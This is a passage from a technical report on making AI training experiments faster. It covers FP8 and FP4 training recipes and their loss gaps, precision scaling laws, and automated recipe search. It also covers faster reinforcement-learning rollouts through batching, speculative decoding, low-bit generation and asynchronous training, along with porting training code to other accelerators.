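| FP8, type E5M2 | 5 | 2 | 57,344 | 1/4 |
| FP8, type E4M3 | 4 | 3 | 448 | 1/8 |
| FP4 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 1/2 |

BF16 is the usual baseline for training. It is less precise than FP16, but *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends it because its range is so wide that numbers almost never overflow.

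The H100's doubled 8-bit rate follows a general pattern. Halving the bits per number lets the same wires carry twice as many numbers to the arithmetic units, so the rate can at most double unless the chip's designers add circuits for the smaller format. According to NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), the company's GB200 chip multiplies 8-bit matrices at twice its BF16 rate and 4-bit matrices at four times its BF16 rate. The GB300 exceeds this pattern, multiplying 4-bit matrices at six times its BF16 rate.

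### A value lost to rounding

Suppose a chip has to store 0.02, 0.06, −0.11 and 0.24 in FP4, a 4-bit floating-point format. The smallest positive number in FP4 is 0.5, so anything smaller than 0.25 in magnitude rounds to zero, including all four of these values.

A scaling factor keeps them close to their original values. The largest value is 0.24 and the largest FP4 number is 6, so the chip divides every value by 0.24/6, or 0.04. This gives 0.5, 1.5, −2.75 and 6, which round to 0.5, 1.5, −3 and 6. Multiplying by 0.04 again gives 0.02, 0.06, −0.12 and 0.24. Only the third value has changed, from −0.11 to −0.12.

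An outlier can undo this. If the last value were 2.4 instead of 0.24, the factor would be 0.4. The first two values would round to zero, and the third would come back as −0.2. Smaller blocks limit this error because an outlier affects only the values that share its factor.

NVFP4, NVIDIA's 4-bit format, stores an 8-bit scaling factor for every 16 numbers, which brings storage to 4.5 bits per number. It also stores one 32-bit factor for the whole matrix. MXFP4, an open standard, stores one factor for every 32 numbers, and that factor must be a power of two. If the largest number in a block is slightly above 3, rounding the factor up to a power of two can leave the format's two largest values, 4 and 6, unused.

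NVIDIA compared NVFP4 and MXFP4 by training a model with 8 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens in each format. The final loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, was about 1.5% higher than BF16's with NVFP4 and 2.5% higher with MXFP4. The MXFP4 model needed 36% more tokens to match the NVFP4 model's loss.

### The choices in a recipe

Low-precision recipes mostly change the matrix multiplications in a model's linear layers, which do more than 90% of the arithmetic in training. Attention, normalization and the model's first and last layers usually stay in 16 or 32 bits. The optimizer also keeps a 32-bit master copy of the parameters, because each correction is tiny and could be lost to rounding. For example, if a parameter is 1 and the correction is 0.001, BF16 rounds the sum back to 1, leaving the parameter unchanged.

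Some linear layers need more bits too. When every linear layer used 4 bits, NVIDIA's models diverged, meaning that the loss rose instead of falling. The last few layers caused most of the divergence. For its main run, with a 12-billion-parameter model, NVIDIA used BF16 for the linear layers in the first two and last eight of the 62 blocks, which were about 16% of all the linear layers.

The shape of the scaling blocks matters as well as their size. The backward pass reads each weight matrix in the other direction, so if each scaling factor covered a line of 16 weights, the same weight would round differently in the two passes. The corrections would then be calculated for a slightly different model from the one that made the predictions. NVIDIA avoids this by using one factor for each 16-by-16 square of weights.

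Ordinary rounding can also push many numbers in the same direction. Stochastic rounding avoids this by rounding up or down at random, with probabilities that make the average correct. For example, it rounds 1.1 to 1.5 a fifth of the time and to 1 otherwise. NVIDIA found that its 12-billion-parameter model needed stochastic rounding for gradients, the corrections that flow through the backward pass. Using it for weights or activations (the numbers that pass from layer to layer) made a smaller model diverge, probably because each rounding error is larger.

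Mixing the numbers before rounding them can reduce the effect of outliers. A Hadamard transform replaces each group with scaled sums and differences of its members, so the pair 8 and 0 becomes 5.7 and 5.7. Applying matching transforms to the two matrices being multiplied leaves their product unchanged. NVIDIA does this only when calculating corrections to the weights in the backward pass.

The last choice is when to switch back to more bits. In NVIDIA's main 4-bit run, which lasted 10 trillion tokens, switching to BF16 after 8.2 trillion closed the loss gap. Switching only the forward pass cut the gap from 1.5% to 0.5% while using BF16 for just 6% of the run's arithmetic.

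### The results to beat

People designed the recipes that set the current standard. In 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, on 14.8 trillion tokens, mostly with 8-bit arithmetic. In DeepSeek's trials on smaller models, the loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss from training in BF16, a 16-bit format. *SNIP* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reuses DeepSeek's scaling scheme, which gives one scaling factor to every 128 activations or gradients and one to every 128-by-128 block of weights.

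NVIDIA's 12-billion-parameter run reduced training to 4 bits, and NVIDIA then used the NVFP4 format for the 550-billion-parameter *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) combines the best parts of several published recipes into one called Mosaic. Mosaic chooses between two scaling factors for each block and replaces plain stochastic rounding with a method that is also correct on average but makes smaller errors. *Full-Stack FP4* (2026) extends 4-bit numbers to attention and the optimizer, though it was tested only on chips that simulated 4-bit arithmetic.

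| 4-bit run | Parameters | Tokens | Loss gap | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* | 12 billion | 10 trillion | Just over 1.5% | 8-bit training |
| Agrusa and colleagues, Mosaic | 8 billion | 1 trillion | Under 1.2% | BF16 |
| Agrusa and colleagues, Mosaic | 30 billion | 1 trillion | Under 0.81% | BF16 |
| *Full-Stack FP4* | 3 billion | 64 billion | 0.84% | BF16 |
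| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | 550 billion | 20 trillion | Under 0.4% | Short BF16 continuations |

On the 30-billion-parameter model, Mosaic's gap was 0.36 percentage points smaller than that of NVIDIA's 2025 recipe, a difference far larger than the variation between repeated runs. Nemotron 3 Ultra's figure is less certain because NVIDIA never trained the model in BF16 from start to finish. Instead, it switched copies of the model to BF16 at three points and trained each for another 74 billion tokens. This method may understate how far ahead a full BF16 run would have been.

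### How much faster training becomes

None of these studies shows a fourfold speedup, because a training step also includes attention, communication and converting numbers between formats. Pan and colleagues cite speedups of 1.3x to 1.4x over BF16 for whole 8-bit training runs. *Monarch-Muon* (2026) reports that 8-bit multiplication cut the time of a full step by 14% to 15%, a speedup of about 1.17x. *ZGCM-1* (2026) attributes a speedup of about 1.5x to its 8-bit setup, but this includes other changes to the training system.

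For 4-bit training, *Quartet II* (2026) measured speedups of 1.48 to 1.68 times over BF16 on NVIDIA's B200, rising with model size from 3.3 billion to 11 billion parameters. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) reports a speedup of about 20% from using NVFP4 in a real run, but only for the first 4.5 trillion of 6 trillion tokens. If tokens in both stages would take equally long in BF16, the whole run was about 1.14 times as fast as it would have been in BF16.

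A loss gap can cancel much of this speedup. In NVIDIA's comparison of formats, one percentage point of loss corresponded to 36% more tokens. At that rate, closing a gap of 1.5% would take about 1.6 times as many tokens, cancelling the gain from a step that runs 1.6 times as fast. Closing a gap of 0.5% would take about 1.17 times as many and leave a net gain of roughly a third. This is a crude estimate from one model, but it explains why switching back to BF16 is so useful. Many experiments don't need the lowest possible loss, though, as long as low precision raises the loss by the same amount for both ideas being compared.

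### Damage that appears late

A recipe can seem stable for a long time before training diverges. Agrusa and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with every linear layer in 4 bits, and it diverged only after 300 billion tokens. Keeping the last 15% of the network in BF16 prevented the divergence. An earlier study had used a similar recipe without this protection, but only to train small models for a short time.

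Nemotron 3 Ultra's training diverged after about 8 trillion tokens. NVIDIA traced the fault to a change made to save communication time, which added up one layer's corrections in BF16 instead of 32 bits. Some of those corrections came from extra parts of the model that predict later tokens. The recipe deliberately kept these corrections small, and BF16 rounded them away. Training recovered after NVIDIA went back to an earlier checkpoint and restored the 32-bit sums.

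The run diverged again at around 16 trillion tokens. Switching everything to BF16 did not stop the divergence, so 4-bit arithmetic may not have been the cause, and NVIDIA never found what was. The company went back to the 15-trillion-token point, began lowering the learning rate (the size of each correction) and ended the run at 20 trillion.

Small trials can also fail to show which parts of a recipe matter. In NVIDIA's 2025 study, the size of the Hadamard transform made almost no difference to a 1.2-billion-parameter model, but a transform that was too small hurt a 12-billion-parameter model.

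The average loss can hide damage to particular skills. NVIDIA's 4-bit and 8-bit models scored almost the same on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning (62.58% and 62.62%), but the 4-bit model averaged 56.67% on coding tests, compared with 59.52% for the 8-bit model. NVIDIA suspects that noise in the coding tests explains the gap. Conversely, *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes switching a 4-bit run to 8 bits near the end, which improved the loss but brought no lasting gain on any task.

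### Scaling laws for precision

A scaling law predicts a model's loss from its number of parameters N and its number of training tokens D. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, proposed that fewer bits act like fewer parameters. *QuEST* (2025) uses a simple version of this idea:

L = A(eN)^(−α) + BD^(−β) + E

A, B, E, α and β are constants that researchers fit to real runs, and e is the fraction of its parameters that the model effectively keeps at a given precision. If e is 0.8, a model with 1.25 billion parameters in 4 bits should do as well as one with 1 billion in 16 bits. The larger model needs 1.25 times as much arithmetic, so if 4-bit training is 1.5 times as fast, the run takes 0.83 times as long as the 16-bit run. If e is 0.6, the 4-bit model must have 1.67 billion parameters to match it, and the run takes 1.11 times as long. Low precision saves time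 only if e times the speedup factor is above 1. QuEST found the best trade-off at about 4 bits.

The laws give different predictions for long runs. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) finds that Kumar and colleagues' formula fits poorly at low precision, and that beyond a certain amount of data, more training makes a low-precision model worse. Larger models and smaller scaling blocks raise this limit. In *Rethinking Shrinkage Bias in LLM FP4 Pretraining* (2026), by contrast, the fitted gap between 4-bit training and BF16 shrinks as compute grows, though it does not disappear. Nemotron 3 Ultra's gap stayed about the same after 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens (0.27%, 0.28% and 0.25% just after each switch to BF16). So if there is a point past which more data does harm, it seems to lie beyond the longest 4-bit runs with good recipes.

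### Automated search

Automated search over bit widths began with models that were already trained. *HAQ* (2018) used reinforcement learning to choose the number of bits for each layer. In each round, a neural network proposed bit widths, and the system reduced them if they exceeded limits on speed, memory or power. The model's accuracy after a short training run served as the score. *Design Automation for Efficient Deep Learning Computing* (2019) reported that HAQ was more accurate than a fixed 8-bit format at the same speed, but that the best bit widths for one chip were not the best for another. HAQ made models more efficient to run but did not make training more efficient, since it started from a finished model and then trained it further.

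SNIP, the system by Pan and colleagues, searches during training instead. It works in four steps:

1. It runs an ordinary BF16 step and records how much error rounding would cause in each layer.
2. It adds a little random noise in two further passes to see how errors spread through the model.
3. It estimates how much 4-bit arithmetic in each layer would raise the loss and distort the corrections.
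4. A standard optimization program picks the layers for 4 bits that do the least damage, given the share of arithmetic that has to use 4 bits. The rest use 8 bits.

SNIP can repeat this about every 100,000 steps. Pan and colleagues tested it on a 1-billion-parameter model, requiring 75% of the linear layers' arithmetic to use 4 bits. With SNIP choosing the layers, the model's average test score was 44.21, compared with 44.22 in BF16. Choosing layers at random or by the size of their rounding errors lowered the score to about 34. SNIP's score dropped similarly when the 4-bit share rose from 80% to 85%.

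The advantage was smaller on a 70-billion-parameter model with half the arithmetic in 4 bits. There, a simple hand-written rule (4 bits for the middle half of the layers, 8 for the rest) also kept the loss close to BF16's. The team had no chips that support 4-bit arithmetic, so it did not measure running times. Most tests continued BF16 training for only a short period, so they would have missed damage that appears after hundreds of billions of tokens.

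Language-model agents have had clearer success with recipes for serving finished models. *QDA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gave an agent based on Claude Opus 5.5 a library of 21 methods for converting a model to fewer bits. The agent combines methods, builds the converted model and compares its next-token probabilities with the original's, which takes minutes, whereas a full evaluation of one version takes 23 to 86 GPU-hours. The agent also tests promising versions by having them write long answers. In one search, a version that did well on the probability comparison cut off 12 of 191 answers, compared with 3 for the original model, and the agent added training on long answers to fix this.

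Each search used 64 GPU-hours. Across four models, the resulting recipes beat the best public recipe by an average of 0.9 percentage points with 4-bit weights and 2.2 with 3-bit weights. But the agent added only part of this gain. On one model only, Li and colleagues also tried two ordinary search programs with the same library, and these came within 0.1 points of the agent at 4 bits. The agent led by more in the harder formats, though at 3 bits on that model it still fell 0.2 points short of the best public recipe.

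These conversions help with evaluations and generating rollouts, but they do not speed up the training step. Automated search has so far added little to the training recipes people designed. SNIP improved the choice of layers in short, emulated tests, but the long 4-bit runs use recipes that researchers built by comparing one technique at a time.

The compute required is probably the main reason. Schmid's *How Autoresearch will change Small Language Models adoption* describes an agent that ran about 700 short experiments in two days, at about 12 an hour, and cut the training time of a small model from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. Five-minute runs like these are too short to separate good 4-bit recipes from bad ones. Agrusa and colleagues found that the ranking of their recipes did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and that weaker recipes often looked better early on. Training their 30-billion-parameter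 model, which uses 3.2 billion parameters per token, on 150 billion tokens takes about 2.9 × 10²¹ operations. Testing a single recipe at that length would take one H100 2,700 hours at 30% utilization, about 40 times QDA's budget for a whole search.

### When a cheap format changes the winner

An experiment usually compares two ideas, so a low-precision format is safe if it harms both equally. Suppose idea A's loss is 0.3% lower than idea B's in BF16, but A produces more outliers. If 4-bit training raises A's loss by 0.9% and B's by 0.5%, B appears better by 0.1%. The group then drops the better idea and can't detect the mistake from its results.

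Such reversals do occur. In *Beyond Outliers*, Vlassis and Ashkboos (2025) trained models of 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters with six optimizers, first at full precision and then with low-precision rounding during training. The optimizers that did well at full precision were not always the best with rounding. The ranking of conversion methods can also change with the number of bits. In Li and colleagues' tests on one model, AWQ was 5.1 percentage points more accurate than GPTQ with 4-bit weights but 12.3 points less accurate with 3-bit weights.

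A reversal can mislead when researchers choose ideas in one format and use them in another. If the final model will also use 4 bits, the 4-bit experiment may be the better guide. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) makes a similar point about serving, where an optimizer with a slightly worse BF16 loss may be preferable if its models are much easier to convert to fewer bits.

### A test for changed rankings

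A research group can test a cheap format on ideas it has already compared in the format it trusts:

1. Choose about 20 past comparisons, including close ones and several that change the optimizer, the normalization or the size of activations.
2. Repeat them in the cheap format, with the same data and the same starting parameters.
3. For each pair, subtract B's loss from A's in both formats. The change in this difference shows whether the cheap format favours one idea.
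4. Compare the change with the noise between repeated runs, and repeat the pairs that are too close to call.
5. Repeat a few pairs with a larger model and a longer run, since some damage appears only there.

Noise sets the smallest effect the test can detect. When Agrusa and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter recipe three times, the final losses on validation text kept out of training differed by up to 0.064%. That suggests a typical error of about 0.04% per run. The change in step 3 combines four runs, so its typical error is twice as large, and only a change above roughly 0.15% would be convincing. Running everything four times would lower that threshold to about 0.08%. Small, short experiments are often noisier, so a group has to measure its own variation.

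The number of pairs matters too, because even if all 20 pairs keep their order, the true rate of reversals could still be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level. Li and colleagues checked their quick score this way and found that it put 82% of 44 pairs in the same order as a full evaluation. A score like that is good enough to discard weak candidates but not to choose between the best two.

The same applies to a lower-precision format that passes most of the test. Suppose a group has 500 chip-days, a BF16 ablation takes 5 of them, and 8-bit training is 1.3 times as fast. The group could run 130 ablations in 8-bit instead of 100 in BF16. If it sets aside 50 chip-days to repeat the ten most promising ones in BF16, it can still screen 117 ideas. It should use BF16 from the start for any kind of idea whose ranking changed in the test, such as a new optimizer.

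## Faster generation for reinforcement learning experiments

In most recent reinforcement learning experiments, generating the rollouts takes longer than learning from them. Faster kernels and smaller number formats speed up generation, as do better ways to schedule answers, draft them, and overlap their generation with training. But the rollouts are also the training data, so speeding up their generation can change what the model learns.

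### One step of reinforcement learning

A step usually goes like this:

1. The training program sends the model's latest parameters to an inference engine, a separate program built for fast generation, such as vLLM or SGLang.
2. The engine generates a group of answers, often 8 or 16, to each problem in a batch.
3. A program checks each answer, or another model scores it.
4. The training program compares each answer's score with the average for its group. It then adjusts the parameters so that better-than-average answers become more likely and worse ones less likely.

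According to *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025), a typical run with a 32-billion-parameter model uses about 8,000 answers per step. Generating one step's answers with a model of this size takes 15 to 20 minutes, according to *SortedRL* (2026). At that rate, generation alone would take five to seven days in a 500-step experiment.

*Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) compares 80 methods for making rollouts more efficient. It cites earlier measurements in which generation took about 70%, 85% and over 90% of a training step. In its own tests, generation took 49% with ordinary production answers and 58% with longer reasoning. The share rises with answer length. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports 84% for a coding model and 91% for a mathematics model when answers could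 run to 16,000 tokens, and over 95% at 32,000. Small experiments also spend much of their time on generation. In *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026), it took at least half the training time of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on four GPUs.

The share of time spent on generation can also change within one project. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) describes training a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. At first, generation took 23% of the time and updating the model took 41%. In the next stage, the model's answers grew longer, and generation took 87% of a typical step.

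### Waiting for the longest answer

Answers in the same batch differ greatly in length, and ordinary training has to wait for the last one. In a test with Llama 3.1 8B from *EfficientRollout* (2026), half the answers finished within 10 seconds and 99% within 30, but the last took about 123 seconds. Waiting for the final 1% therefore took up about three quarters of the generation time.

Spreading the answers over more chips doesn't speed up the last answer, because the model writes one token at a time and each token depends on those before it. For every token, the chip must read all the parameters. An 8-billion-parameter model takes up 16 billion bytes at 16 bits per parameter, which an H100 needs 4.8 milliseconds to read, so an answer of 16,384 tokens takes at least 78 seconds. The chip could use the same read to write the next token of 100 different answers, but near the end of a batch it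 may be writing only one. Chips that have finished all their answers sit idle. *History Rhymes* found that the first GPU to finish was idle for about 76% of the generation phase.

### Batching and caching

One remedy is to batch answers of similar length together. Suppose two successive batches each contain one answer that takes 120 seconds, while the rest take 30. Each batch takes as long as its longest answer, so the two take 240 seconds in total. Putting both long answers in the same batch reduces the total to 120 + 30 = 150 seconds, a speedup of 1.6 times.

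The system has to predict answer lengths. Some systems train a predictor, while Seer finishes one answer from each group first and uses its length to predict the lengths of the others. Gholipour and colleagues report that RollPacker, which groups answers by predicted length, made whole runs 2.03 to 2.56 times as fast. But long answers often come from hard problems, so grouping by length can give the model mostly easy problems in one step and mostly hard ones in another.

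Another system, APRIL, starts more answers than it needs, stops when enough have finished, and continues the unfinished ones in a later step. It raised throughput by 22.5%, and by 44% in the best case. As a side effect, an older version of the model writes the first part of each continued answer.

Engines also keep intermediate results for every earlier token in a key-value cache to avoid recalculating them. For the model Qwen3-8B, this cache needs about 147,000 bytes per token at 16 bits, or 3 billion bytes for a 20,000-token answer. An H100 with 80 billion bytes of memory therefore has room for only about 20 such answers beside the model. When the memory is full, the engine interrupts some answers and has to repeat part of the work later.

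Storing the cache in 8 bits instead of 16 doubles the number of tokens it can hold. Qiu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *FP8-RL* that this alone made generation 38% faster, mainly because the engine interrupted fewer answers. The rounding slightly changes the probabilities of later tokens. An engine can also reuse the cache for text that several answers share, but only until the next parameter update, because the cache was computed with the old parameters.

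A system can also avoid generating answers that won't affect training. If every answer in a group gets the same score, none is better than average, so the group contributes nothing to the update. A model that solves a problem 90% of the time will get every answer right in 43% of groups of eight. GRESO uses past scores to skip problems likely to produce such groups, and according to Gholipour and colleagues it needed as little as 30% of the usual rollouts to reach the same accuracy. Skipping problems changes the mix the model trains on, and if a system drops a problem permanently, nobody will notice if the model gets worse at it.

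### Speculative decoding

In speculative decoding, a small draft model writes several tokens ahead, and the large model checks them all in one pass. The large model's parameters then have to be read only once for several tokens. If the draft model gave a token probability p and the large model gives it probability q, the system accepts the token with probability

min(1, q/p)

as *SPEC-RL* (2025) sets out. After a rejection, the system discards the rest of the draft and picks a replacement from the tokens whose probability the draft model had set too low.

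Suppose only two tokens are possible. The draft model gives A 60% and B 40%, while the large model gives A 45% and B 55%. The system accepts every B and three quarters of the As (0.45/0.60), so A appears 45% of the time. The rejected As, 15% of all tokens, become Bs, bringing B to 55%. The output therefore has exactly the large model's probabilities, and the same is true however poor the draft model is.

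Iso, Mitra and colleagues (2026) added this method to NVIDIA's reinforcement learning software in *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding*. They used 32 GPUs to train two 8-billion-parameter models on mathematics, one that could already reason at length and one that had only had basic training. The table gives the average seconds per step.

| Stage | Reasoning model, before | Reasoning model, after | Basic model, before | Basic model, after |
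|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generating | 133.6 | 87.0 | 100.0 | 56.6 |
| Recalculating probabilities | 17.9 | 18.1 | 17.8 | 18.1 |
| Updating the model | 31.4 | 30.5 | 31.3 | 30.5 |
| Other work | 2.4 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| Whole step | 185.3 | 137.4 | 151.2 | 107.5 |

The whole step became 1.35 times as fast for the reasoning model and 1.41 times as fast for the basic one, and accuracy improved at the same rate as before. Each pass produced an average of 3.32 tokens for the basic model. By Amdahl's law, the whole step would have been 1.86 times as fast if drafting and checking had taken no extra time.

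The extra time needed to check draft tokens depends on the number of answers in the batch. Generation does about one operation per byte of parameters for each answer, and an H100 reaches its arithmetic limit at about 295 operations per byte. With only a few answers, checking extra tokens adds almost no time. But if the draft model generates three tokens ahead, the large model processes four tokens per answer, and the chip reaches its limit at about 74 answers instead of 295.

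This probably explains why longer drafts slowed generation. For the reasoning model, drafting three tokens ahead raised generation to 1.53 times its original speed, but drafting five lowered it to 0.84 times and drafting seven to 0.71. *BubbleSpec* (2026) also notes that draft models lose much of their advantage at the large batches typical of reinforcement learning. But a batch shrinks as short answers finish. *Beat the long tail* (2025) shows the number of unfinished answers dropping sharply after about 100 tokens, so speculative decoding can still help with the longest answers.

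The draft model also has to suit the experiment. When Iso and colleagues used one trained on general chat, the reasoning model's generation speedup fell from 1.53-fold to 1.19-fold. They also project a 2.5-fold speedup for training a 235-billion-parameter model, but that figure comes from a simulator.

### Generation with fewer bits

Qiu and colleagues also ran the engine's matrix multiplications in 8 bits while training in BF16. At every step, their system converts the new parameters to 8 bits before loading them into the engine. Generation became 10% to 20% faster for Qwen3-8B and 30% to 50% faster for a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. Adding an 8-bit cache raised the gain for Qwen3-8B to 44%. But the 8-bit copy differs slightly from the model being trained, and accuracy fell when the team did not correct for the difference.

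Generating with four-bit precision did far more damage. *QUADS* (Zhuge, Yu et al., 2026) reports tests at Alibaba in which training collapsed after about 150 steps. The model averaged 51.4% on four benchmarks, compared with 73.2% when the engine used BF16.

Most of the harm came from rounding activations. The training program can round the weights exactly as the engine does, but the two programs calculate slightly different activations, and rounding does not remove the difference. Zhuge and colleagues therefore rounded only the weights in training and added a correction in the engine for the activations with the largest errors. The average score recovered to 72.9%, and generation was about 16% faster than in 8 bits.

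### Asynchronous training

In asynchronous training, the engine starts on the next answers without waiting for the update. Suppose generation takes 70 seconds of a 100-second step, and the chips are idle for half of that time, on average, while they wait for long answers. Working on the next batch during the idle time can shorten each step by up to 35 seconds, a speedup of up to 1.54 times. More overlap brings no further gain once the idle time is gone.

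Gholipour and colleagues list a 2.77x throughput gain for AReaL, an asynchronous system, and training steps 10.7 times as fast for LlamaRL, which trained a 405-billion-parameter model. Such figures depend heavily on the baseline. StreamRL was up to 2.12 times as fast as a widely used open system, but at most 1.41 times as fast as a stronger baseline that StreamRL's developers built.

As a side effect, the model learns from answers written by an older version of itself. LlamaRL allows a lag of one update. Training with VCPO, another method, reportedly stays stable with a lag of up to 128 updates because VCPO makes smaller corrections when the old answers are less useful. Nobody has compared these methods at the same lag, so it is unclear how much old data reduces accuracy.

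The relevant measure of an experiment's speed is the chip time it needs to reach a given accuracy. If asynchronous training makes each step 1.8 times as fast but needs 20% more steps, the experiment is only 1.5 times as fast. Only 12 of the 80 methods in the survey came with measurements of both running time and the amount of generation needed.

Speedups from different methods rarely multiply, because several of the methods remove the same idle time. Iso and colleagues found that speculative decoding made each step 1.24 times as fast in an asynchronous run, compared with 1.35 times when generation and training did not overlap. The gain was smaller in the asynchronous run because much of the generation already happened during training.

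### When the two copies disagree

Low-bit generation and asynchronous training both widen the gap between the copy of the model that generates answers and the copy that learns from them. Even with identical parameters and number formats, the two copies give slightly different probabilities because the generation engine and the training program add numbers in different orders. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates the effect of lag between the copies, which grows with the size of the updates, from the numerical difference, which stays roughly constant. A new kernel that only the generation engine uses can add to the numerical difference even if it passes an ordinary tolerance test.

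The update assumes that the training copy wrote the answers. If the generating copy keeps writing tokens to which the training copy assigns low probability, those tokens have too much influence and push the parameters in the wrong direction. The changed model then writes the next answers, and the gap between the two copies can grow until training collapses. According to *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the problem is worst in mixture-of-experts models, where a tiny numerical difference can send a token through a different part of the network.

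The usual correction is importance weighting. The training program multiplies each token's contribution to the update by

w = π_train(a | s) / π_gen(a | s)

Here a is the token, s is the text before it, and π_train and π_gen are the probabilities that the training and generating copies give the token. If the generating copy writes a token 10% of the time and the training copy would write it 15% of the time, each appearance gets a weight of 1.5. On average, the token then has the same influence as if the training copy had written the text.

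A rare token can get a very large weight. If the probabilities are 2% and 0.1%, w is 20, and a few such tokens can dominate an update. Truncated importance sampling caps w at a fixed limit C, which Qiu and colleagues set to 2. The cap makes the updates less noisy, but they are no longer correct on average because tokens above the limit count less than they should.

Some methods weight a whole answer by the product of its token weights. Even if every token weight is only 1.01, an answer of 1,000 tokens gets a weight of about 21,000. *P1-VL* (2026) uses the geometric mean of the token weights instead, and masks answers on which the two copies disagree too much.

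These corrections don't always work. One of Qiu and colleagues' runs, which trained a mixture-of-experts model in BF16 and generated in 8 bits, crashed near step 700 despite truncated weights. A 500-step experiment would have ended before the crash. Training in 8 bits as well kept the two copies closer and avoided the crash, but did not noticeably speed up the training part of the step.

*Towards Full Pipeline FP8 Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) reports instability even when generation and training both use 8 bits. Reinforcement learning programs often ignore tokens whose probability seems to have changed beyond set limits since the model wrote them. Rounding errors made some tokens from bad answers appear to exceed these limits, so training stopped discouraging them. Adjusting the limits to match BF16 fixed this for models with 8 to 32 billion parameters.

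*Beyond Precision* (2026) reports that importance weighting sometimes only delayed a collapse, and proposes lowering the learning rate. Other teams try to remove the numerical difference itself, for example with kernels whose results do not depend on the batch size.

### OpenAI's serving gains applied to rollouts

AI systems have also begun to improve generation software. In July 2026, OpenAI described how GPT-5.6 Sol, working through Codex, sped up the software that serves its models to users. The model analysed traffic, found chips with too much or too little work and tested new rules for distributing requests. It found steps in the calculation of each token that the software could do in advance, skip or do in parallel. It also rewrote production kernels on its own in Triton and Gluon, another of OpenAI's kernel languages. These rewritten kernels and its broader kernel improvements together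 account for the 20% cut in serving costs.

GPT-5.6 Sol then redesigned its own draft model. It planned and ran hundreds of experiments on the draft model's size, structure and features. It also started and monitored training, stepping in when hardware failed or training became unstable. The new draft model raised token-generation efficiency by more than 15%. Engineers also used GPT-5.6 Sol to choose batch sizes, cache settings and ways of dividing the model between chips for each kind of traffic, because there were too many combinations to search by hand. OpenAI gives no separate figure for this tuning or for the better distribution of requests, and does not describe the code it started from.

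All these results are for serving users. To see what they might be worth to researchers, suppose that both gains carried over fully to rollouts and were independent. The cut in serving costs is again a factor of 1.25, and with the draft model's 1.15 the total is 1.44. If rollouts took 70% of a step, the step would become 1/(0.3 + 0.7/1.44), or 1.27, times as fast. A group could then run about 27% more reinforcement learning experiments. Other assumptions give quite different results:

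| Gains that carry over | Rollouts' share of a step | Extra experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 90% | 38% |
| Both | 70% | 27% |
| Both | 50% | 18% |
| Kernels only | 70% | 16% |
| Draft model only | 70% | 10% |

The draft model's gain is less likely than the kernel gain to carry over to reinforcement learning experiments. OpenAI designed the draft model for finished models and users' requests, while an experiment changes the model at every step and may use only mathematics problems. The kernel gain may come partly from faster prompt processing, which matters little when answers are long. Researchers may also have had some of the faster kernels already.

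The gains may not be independent either. If the new kernels speed up the large model but not the draft model, drafting takes a larger share of the remaining time. In asynchronous training, much of the generation happens while other chips update the model, so faster generation shortens each step by less unless the group moves some generating chips to training.

Even the full 27% applies only to reinforcement learning experiments, which took 300 of the 1,000 chip-days in the earlier budget. If the group kept the same mix of experiments, it could run only about 7% more in total.

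### How often agents succeed at serving code

OpenAI's later figures show that agents usually still need help with this kind of work. In November 2026, OpenAI estimated that between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded without human intervention at 25% of tasks in writing inference and serving code and 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task*, 2026).

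This is consistent with the July account, which describes successful projects, while the 25% also counts tasks that went badly. Agents that fail often can still produce a fast kernel if a test and a timer show which attempts worked. Gemini wrote its multi-GPU kernel for NVIDIA's reinforcement learning software this way. Changes to a whole generation system are harder to check because a fault may appear only after hundreds of training steps.

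Agents may have finished some of the other 75% of tasks with help. But that help takes engineers' time, which limits how quickly a laboratory can turn ideas for faster rollouts into working software.

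## Moving training code to other accelerators

A faster kernel helps only on chips that a group's code can already use. Many groups own or can rent other chips. Meta, for example, runs NVIDIA GPUs, AMD GPUs and its own chip, MTIA, partly to save money and partly to avoid depending on one supplier. But engineers have spent years tuning AI software for NVIDIA GPUs, and the same code may crash, run slowly or train a worse model on another chip. Porting means changing the code so that it works well on the new chip.

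A group with several types of chip can calculate its usable capacity as

C = h₁r₁q₁ + h₂r₂q₂ + … + hₙrₙqₙ

For each chip type, h is the number of chip-hours, r is the speed of the group's jobs relative to their speed on its main chip, and q is the share of jobs that run correctly. On the main chip, r and q are both 1. If no job runs correctly on a chip, q is zero and the chip adds nothing, however fast it is. A speedup raises r on chips that already work, and the roofline limits how high r can go. A first successful port raises q from zero, which adds chip-hours that the group could not use before.

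### The steps of a port

A port usually goes like this:

1. Run the original program on the new chip and fix whatever stops it, such as old library versions, calls that exist only on NVIDIA GPUs, and operations that have no kernel for the new chip.
2. Translate custom kernels into a language that the new chip supports.
3. Choose new tile sizes and other settings, because the old ones suited a different chip.
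4. Compare the results of individual operations, since number formats and rounding may differ.
5. Switch to the new chip's communication library and test the program on several chips.
6. Train the original and the port on the same data from the same starting parameters, and compare their loss curves.

Coding agents are good at getting a program to run and at translating and tuning individual kernels, where each change is easy to test. Specialists still have to handle matrix-multiplication libraries, unexplained differences in the loss, and communication between accelerators.

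### Missing operators

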